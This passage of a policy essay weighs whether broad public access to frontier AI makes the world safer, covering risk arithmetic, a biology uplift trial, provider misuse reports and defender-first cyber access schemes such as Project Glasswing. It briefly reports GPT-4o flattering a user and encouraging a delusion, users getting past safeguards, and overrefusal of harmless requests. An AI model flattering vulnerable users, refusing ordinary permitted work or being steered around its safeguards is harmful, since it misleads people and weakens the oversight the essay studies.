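By November 2026, AI had advanced a great deal, and the argument had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI company chiefs and some of the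 industry's strongest critics take only AI's power seriously. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are.

If slow clinical trials hold back medicines that AI has helped to discover, Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they look for protections that don't depend on aligning models or keeping them from malicious users. That prediction does not show that wide access is safer. Someone could agree that society needs far more resilience and still want to delay the spread of each new capability, and Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

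### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI claims that wide access makes the world safer. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026), wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world can then help to build resilience. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The company's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, makes a similar comparison to fire and fire-resistant buildings in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The early OpenAI team thought that making AI beneficial mainly meant solving technical alignment, but the Foundation now considers this only one part of the task.

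The comparison with cars is useful for harms that occur one at a time. A typical crash kills a few people at most, and engineers could study thousands of crashes while cars improved over decades. The comparison is of little use for a harm that could kill millions of people the first time it occurred.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, turns the argument into proposals for US law. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants these rules to protect "the beneficial process of iterative deployment". It also asks the government to invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and to override state laws on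 the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the plan describes this override in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. Companies could keep releasing models quickly while the government was still building the institutions meant to learn from each release.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position. It sells access to its models, and evaluators with the power to stop a release could delay its revenue. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again defends the free version of ChatGPT on grounds of economic opportunity. This is a reason to look for support for the safety argument from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

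OpenAI has also taken positions that could cost it money. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that resilience can keep pace. OpenAI has since said it is slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. In September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

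### Who pays for the lesson

When developers learn from public use, much of the harm falls on users, who did not volunteer for an experiment. Someone whose delusion GPT-4o encouraged gained nothing from it, though later users got a better model. Defenders of early release can reply that a hidden fault will hurt somebody whenever the model goes public, and that it may do more damage in a stronger model. This reply is good when only wide use could have revealed the fault, but weaker for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's own testers had found odd. Developers could also bear more of the burden. OpenAI's proposals for federal law would require companies to report serious safety incidents and would not shield them completely from liability.

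Some dangers are too serious to learn about through experience. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) argues that people must detect and deal with dangers before they cause harm, and criticises companies for often releasing models before anyone has evaluated them thoroughly. Bernardi and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that some harms, such as mass job losses that destabilise a society, could become permanent if nobody curbs them in time.

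People can learn from near misses. If somebody tries to get a model's help with a pathogen and fails, the developer may discover a hole in its safeguards without anyone being hurt. But this depends on small failures coming before large ones, and every release that produces near misses also creates a chance of catastrophe. For catastrophic biological risks, people have to rely mostly on forecasts and closed tests.

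### Whether a limited trial would do

A company could try to learn the same things from fewer people. Suppose 100,000 volunteers each held one conversation a day for 30 days. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would have about a 95% chance of occurring at least once. The volunteers would have consented, and the company could watch the trial closely and stop it at any time.

Somebody also has to notice the fault. If one in a hundred people who encountered it recognised and reported it, the company could expect 0.03 reports from the whole trial, compared with five in a week from 500 million users. It might still overlook five reports among many thousands of complaints. A small trial could reveal more than wide public use if the company monitored the trial more carefully.

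OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o can support either side. Its small trial missed the model's flattery, but it measured only whether people liked the model. A longer trial that examined how the model responded to vulnerable users might have caught the problem.

Limited trials are less useful for preparing institutions than for finding faults in a model. A trial of 100,000 volunteers cannot show what happens when most students in a country use a chatbot for homework, and schools outside the trial have little reason to rewrite their exams. The case for broad access is therefore stronger as a way to discover effects that appear only when whole institutions use AI than as a way to find faults in the model.

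### Whether institutions can keep up

Releasing AI in small steps helps only if institutions can respond between releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Few schools, courts or hospitals can assess a change, respond to it and measure the results in two or three months. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

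People inside the industry have begun to say that AI is moving too fast. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs called for international tools that could slow development if AI began to advance beyond human control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to Millar.

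Adaptation was already urgent in at least one field. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes what some people called "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that frontier AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures but was giving his own views, expects other dangerous capabilities to follow soon, each with its own emergency project to use it for good before attackers use it for harm. He expects these projects to overlap, so the same security engineers and officials may have to handle several at once.

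Kapoor and colleagues would reply that people and organisations change slowly, so AI's effects on society will arrive more slowly than new models do. That is plausible for harms that come from adopting AI, such as bad automated decisions in hospitals, because a hospital needs money, training and approval before it can rely on a new system. But slow adoption can put defenders at a disadvantage against attacks, because a criminal group doesn't need such approval and may already be using the new model while the hospital is still deciding whether to buy it.

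## What wide access adds for attackers

Public access to frontier AI equips criminal groups looking for new tools, but also far more people who lack the skill to cause a disaster on their own. The case against counting access as a safety benefit starts with their number, because even if each user is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, every dangerous user added raises the chance that somebody will.

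### Why the number of users matters

Suppose that n people or organisations hold a dangerous capability, and that each has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the table, p is 0.1%. The last column uses the same average but drops the assumption of independence. It is based on a 50% chance that the capability is useless to everyone and a 50% chance that each holder's p is 0.2%.

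| Holders | Yearly chance of catastrophe, independent holders | Yearly chance if all may fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

It is unrealistic to treat attempts as independent, because the holders use the same model, need similar materials and face the same obstacles. If the model's advice fails in a real laboratory, it fails for all of them. This kind of dependence makes large numbers of holders less dangerous than the simple formula implies, but other kinds make them more dangerous, for example when one well-publicised attack inspires imitators.

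Assuming that p is the same for every user is also unrealistic. Nearly all users would never attempt mass murder, but a few might. Suppose that ten of a million users have a p of 1% and the rest have a p of zero. The yearly risk is about 9.6%, and excluding everyone except those ten would not reduce it. The number of users therefore matters less than whether a provider can recognise the dangerous ones, and a provider that accepts anyone with an email address knows very little about its users.

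*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes this reasoning to its extreme by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom expects that in the imagined world hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. At that rate, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have included at least 500 such people. They had no means of destroying a city, so the argument applies to AI only to the extent that a model provides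 the means.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

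The more damage a weapon does per use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if such a team could make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed.

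Bostrom is sceptical of remedies that only reduce the number of dangerous people. He estimates that halving that number would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because very few people could do great damage with the worst ones. He sees more value in screening while a technology is new and only specialists can use it, because the delay gives others time to prepare. He also suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers never own the machines. Hosted access to AI works in much the same way, so his argument is a stronger objection to open weights than to a hosted model with many users, provided that someone monitors how they use it.

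People can also cause disasters while trying to help. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that arises when any one member of a group can act alone. The paper's formula is the same as the one above, except that p is the probability that a well-meaning person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In its model, each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

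Access to AI could increase the number of people able to take a risky action on their own. If a model helped thousands of amateurs alter living organisms, whether an altered organism was released into the wild would depend on the most optimistic of them. Developers face the same problem when several of them could publish the weights of a dangerous model. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position set a higher bar for acting alone, which can restrain conscientious people but has no effect on attackers.

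*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that acting alone is usually harmful, and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. The original paper, by Bostrom and colleagues, allows for this possibility. They think it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine *The Progressive* was wrong to work out and publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block a useful action. If a company, a testing institute and a security agency could each veto a release, the most pessimistic of them would decide, and defenders might go without a model that would have helped them.

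### Who gains most from easy access

Public access probably changes less for a state weapons programme than for a resentful student with a laptop. The state programme has experts, laboratories and money, and can often obtain a comparable model another way. The student lacks these resources and would act only if a capable tool were easy to get. Most of the many-actors argument depends on this kind of opportunistic misuse, because there are few state programmes and a great many resentful people.

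A model's marginal risk is the expected harm it adds beyond what attackers could already cause with existing tools, such as search engines, textbooks and older models. It is the part of A (the harm that wide access adds) that comes from better-equipped attackers. If attackers would succeed 3% of the time with existing tools and 3.3% of the time with a new model, the model adds 0.3 percentage points to their success rate. Getting a chatbot to answer an alarming question does not show marginal risk if a library book answers it equally well.

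In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025), a fellow at Harvard who previously led public policy at Stability AI, wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". He found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. Attackers also have to get past defences outside the model, such as banks that block transactions and firms that control the ingredients of weapons. Brooks therefore wants governments to restrict general-purpose models only when the evidence makes them confident of a risk that they cannot reduce more cheaply.

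A month earlier, Özcan and colleagues had warned against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. A clean record suggests that the models released so far were tolerable, but it is a poor guide to a much more capable one.

Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers release models in quick succession. Suppose each of ten releases raises attackers' chance of success by a tenth over the one before. Each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. However, a company that withholds just the tenth model prevents only about 15% of the total increase, because attackers still have the other nine.

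### What the biology evidence shows

The best public evidence on opportunistic misuse in biology comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had only internet access, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human guidance beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI.

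Their tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
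| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was whether participants completed all three tasks. The gap in cell growing also fell just short of statistical significance, although the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI probably helped somewhat, but it did not make novices competent virologists.

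In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. This may explain the result, because a novice would have trouble noticing such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI also became less convinced that it was helping them.

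So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the completion rates they saw, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the laboratory and materials were already there, nobody had to hide, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project.

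The trial's main limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what a novice could do with a 2026 model that makes fewer mistakes, or with an agent that checks its own work over several days. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Developers' assessments from 2026 cover newer models but rely mostly on expert ratings and written exercises. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It passes the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having passed the first and judged that it had not passed the second. It said this second judgment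 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company also said its tests had found that Fable 5 could offer a would-be weapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, Brooks' description of the advantage as negligible was out of date within a year.

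Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September. Biology experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved them meaningful time and 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Their median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. On a virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

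The reviewers also found errors of scale and guessed figures for yield and dose. People who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into later steps. This fits the trial's results and suggests that a model's high test score overstates how much it helps a beginner. It also suggests that trained people, some of whom may be dangerous, gain more from the model.

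In another exercise, teams that paired biologists with AI experts had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' plans, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. This suggests expertise is becoming less scarce, but only five teams took part, and nobody tested the plans in a field.

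In November, graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams using it had written, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model had not passed the second threshold. But he wants Anthropic to state what result would have meant passing it, and he doubts that these exercises would reveal a sudden jump in advance. A company that compares each model mainly with the one before could approve a long series of small increases.

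This evidence supports moderate concern about opportunistic misuse in biology and stronger concern about misuse by trained people. Another laboratory trial, with current models and many more participants, could show whether novices have begun to catch up.

### Misuse that providers have found

AI providers' records show some of what people have tried to do with the technology outside laboratory trials. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* discloses how people got around the company's safeguards and covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include cyberattacks, misinformation, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the actors included spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda.

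Before 2026, most examples of biological misuse came from research settings. The September cases involved real users, some of whom attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication. He called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models.

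The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models. Haiku and Sonnet are free, and Opus comes with a $20 subscription, so almost anyone could afford the models involved in much of the documented misuse. This supports the claim that attackers take advantage of easy access. However, withholding only the strongest model from the public would still have left these attackers with the models they used.

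Fable may be absent from the cases because its safeguards discouraged attackers, because the public had been able to use it for less than three months of the period, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. The cases prove that attackers use hosted models. But Anthropic says it selected them for being notable and novel, not typical, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is, or how many of the cyberattacks would have happened anyway with a rival's model or older software.

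Not all the attackers in these cases were lone amateurs. Some state-sponsored groups evidently found a commercial model worth using, even though they have more resources than a resentful student. Governments and companies can also misuse capabilities that the public never gets.

### Why biology differs from cybersecurity

A single successful biological attack could kill millions because a pathogen spreads by itself, so the chance of at least one success is the right thing to calculate for biology. Most cyberattacks do limited damage, so the total number of successes matters more, and better defence can offset an increase in attackers. If 1,000 attackers each had a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital in a given year, about 100 would succeed. If public access doubled the number of attackers but also helped hospitals halve each attacker's chance of success, the total would stay at about 100.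 However, a single attack on a power grid or widely used software could still be catastrophic.

Defenders can also respond much faster to a cyberattack than to a new pathogen. A software company can write a fix within hours or days and send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, although hospitals and others may be slow to install it. In 2020, it took about eleven months after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published for a Western country to authorise a fully tested vaccine. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to give them to people one by one. Even a perfect vaccine design on the first day would still have required trials, factories and injections.

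Attackers and defenders share more of the knowledge they need in cybersecurity than in biology. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, so the same capability adds to both A, the harm from attackers, and D, the harm that better defence prevents. Biologists who develop vaccines also use dangerous knowledge, but ordinary people can't protect themselves with a description of a more harmful virus. Giving that description to the wider public would add to A and add almost nothing to D.

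Refusals also burden different people in cybersecurity than in biology. Millions of programmers need help with insecure code, and a provider could hardly vet them all. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and most of them work for institutions whose identity and purpose a provider can check. If classifiers could separate the two fields cleanly, strict limits in biology would have little effect on the public.

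In practice, the safeguards have also hindered legitimate use. During Fable 5's first months, users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped partway through a task. Constantin quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Such mistakes affect patients and students, who get little help from a programme that vets professional biologists.

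Since September, Anthropic has let ordinary users look for flaws in source code, but not create exploits for them. For biology, it set up an access programme in partnership with the US government. Treating the two fields differently makes sense if public access to flaw-finding prevents more attacks than it causes. Nobody has yet counted the attacks prevented or caused, so the difference in speed and cost of defence is a reason to expect that result but doesn't show that it has happened.

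### What a provider can still prevent

The many-actors calculation assumes that every user gets the dangerous capability in full. With a hosted model, the provider can lower p for all users by filtering requests, and can reduce n by banning people it catches. Brooks grants that closed models have this advantage over open ones. Anthropic's precautions for biology include real-time classifiers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and plans for responding quickly when a safeguard fails. The company believes these make the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible".

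Safeguards can be worth having even if they don't stop experts. A person who would act only if it were easy may give up after a few refusals, or after a warning that the provider keeps records. Public access newly enables such people, so safeguards are likely to work best against the group that makes a large number of users dangerous. A trained team with time and money is more likely to persist. Its success adds little risk if it already has another route to the capability. It adds more where no equivalent help exists elsewhere, as Anthropic suggests is the case for some biology.

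When Fable 5's classifiers detected a cyber request, the older model Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In June, the classifiers detected these requests well enough that Anthropic found Fable 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would therefore have gained little in those tests, although Fable 5's underlying model was far stronger. The later decision to let the public search for flaws gave up some of this protection in exchange for better defence.

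The more people have access, the better the safeguards must be. In the earlier example, 1,000 users with a p of 0.1% produced a yearly risk of 63%. Safeguards that prevented 90% of these users' catastrophes would cut the risk to about 9.5%, still well above the 1% risk from ten users without safeguards. To reduce it to 1%, the safeguards would have to prevent 99% of catastrophes. Vetting the ten users could lower their risk further, so public release may require even better safeguards.

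No public measurement shows how close real safeguards come to that standard. When Fable 5.1 was released, testers had found no critical way around its cyber safeguards. But Anthropic reported that the underlying model went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which makes the separate classifiers more important. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic allowed eligible business customers to use Fable 5.1 without having their data retained while it prepared a system to store the records under the customer's control. Businesses have good reasons to want this privacy, but it prevents the provider from reviewing past conversations.

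Restricting access to trusted people does not guarantee better safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, so for eleven months a group the company had chosen worked under weaker safeguards than the public did. Limiting access to a small group lowers risk only if its members are trustworthy or somebody checks what they do.

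A provider that releases a model's weights can't control who uses the model or monitor what they do, and users can fine-tune away its refusals. Once one skilled person publishes a modified copy, even casual attackers can benefit, because downloading it takes far less skill than making it. The many-actors argument is therefore strongest against releasing the weights of models with dangerous biological capabilities, since one successful attack could be catastrophic and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

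## Giving defenders a head start

A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking can give it to defenders first and to the public later, so that the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids can repair weak points before attackers have the same help. During this defender-first window, the developer hopes to achieve much of D (the harm that better defence prevents) while limiting A (the harm that wide access adds) by keeping the number of users small.

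### Differential access

Differential access is the strategy of giving defenders more of a model's capability than attackers get. Besides refusing dangerous requests, the developer has to work out which defenders need the capability and help them use it. A developer that only withholds a model can leave defenders worse off if attackers obtain something similar elsewhere.

| Approach | When it suits | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
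|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, or ones that open models already match | Anyone, with early access or subsidies for important defenders | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Defenders whose identity and work the developer has checked | Complicated to run, and fewer defenders adopt it |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that would give many users the hacking power of a state | A few closely monitored defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments | Most defenders get no direct benefit |

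A developer can mix these approaches. It might give managed access to companies that run power grids and deny the same model to small businesses. Anthropic came close to denying access by default when it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since June it has promoted access to Fable and managed access to Mythos.

A developer decides whether to give a defender a model by considering how much of society depends on that defender and whether it can use the model securely. A large browser maker scores well on both. An attack on a small hospital could kill patients, but the hospital may have nobody who can run a hacking model safely or fix the flaws it finds. Since developers demand more competence as models become more dangerous, such hospitals are likely to be denied the models that threaten them most. An organisation with exclusive access could instead get the hospital's permission to attack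 its systems as a hostile state might, and then tell the hospital what to fix.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its eleven outside partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Fable 5.2 costs now.

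The model had already found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project.

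In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla is close to the ideal recipient of a head start because it controls the code, employs engineers who can fix it, and can send the fixes to users in an update.

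On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

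Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, alongside its partners' work, and publishes a running count of what happened to the flaws it found. The early figures for reports and patches come from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
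|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and, as far as it knew, maintainers patched about three a day. In May it had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have before a flaw becomes public, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and the people who fix open-source software, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. By November the first reason was much weaker, because the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported before August.

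Reporting is slow too, and human review delays it most. Of the flaws reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. Outside security firms had reproduced the other 1,862 before Anthropic reported them. By then, these firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed that 94% of those reviewed were real.

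Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times the open-source total in November. The flaws may have been less severe on average, but the difference suggests that even the strongest model is of limited use to a defender who lacks the people to repair what it finds.

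Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. There is independent evidence that Mythos was unusually good at carrying out attacks, since it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated intrusions. But finding vulnerabilities is a different task, and Mozilla compared Mythos with an older Anthropic model, not a competitor's.

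In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's records in September. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did, putting 91.5% of those both had rated in the top two categories, compared with the maintainers' 51.3%. The headline number of serious flaws may therefore be too high, although the project clearly found many real ones.

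Garrity also found 18 flaws that others had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find the same flaws, and attackers may too. When a flaw waits months for review, defenders therefore lose the head start that the project was meant to give them.

### How defenders get approved

OpenAI began vetting defenders two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model. Willison noted that individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. In April OpenAI added higher levels of verification, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI also gave that model to the US and UK government testing institutes to evaluate.

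OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help check for vulnerable versions instead. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a practice server to run it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, did. Approved users of GPT-5.5 still could not get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

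In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products, and divided access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Days earlier it had delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The tiers differ greatly on the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available under Red, completed 95% of advanced requests in a test, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% under Blue and 1.5% without any approval. Blue mainly spares defenders interruptions in more ordinary work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch.

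Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue users still face the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks therefore has no more freedom with those models than an ordinary customer.

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners itself. It already had a separate scheme that loosened the safeguards on its other models for security professionals, and on 6 October it expanded that scheme into three tiers that include Mythos. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements.

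| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply, and with what evidence | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan, with proof of identity and a description of their work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations that check their testers' backgrounds and can show, for example, a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
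| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations that are entitled to test such systems and can name work that the tier below blocks | Up to 25 | None |

The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It normally keeps records of what members do with the models, and can withdraw access if it sees a violation. These controls matter because checking someone's identity and past work cannot reveal what they will do next year, or whether a criminal will steal their account.

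### How long the head start should be

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a new model as a game. The AI company, called the lab, moves first by choosing the number of rounds, W, in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The lab can also embargo the new model, so that neither has it at any point in the game.

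The attacker and the defender then race over one to three software flaws for 48 week-long rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage in every remaining round. Each side attempts one step per round. Shipping always succeeds, but the chance of success at other steps depends on the step and on which model that side has. Once a patch is out, it reaches about a ninth of the vulnerable machines each week, so the damage from each attack shrinks. But the attacker can also build an exploit by studying the patch to learn what it repairs.

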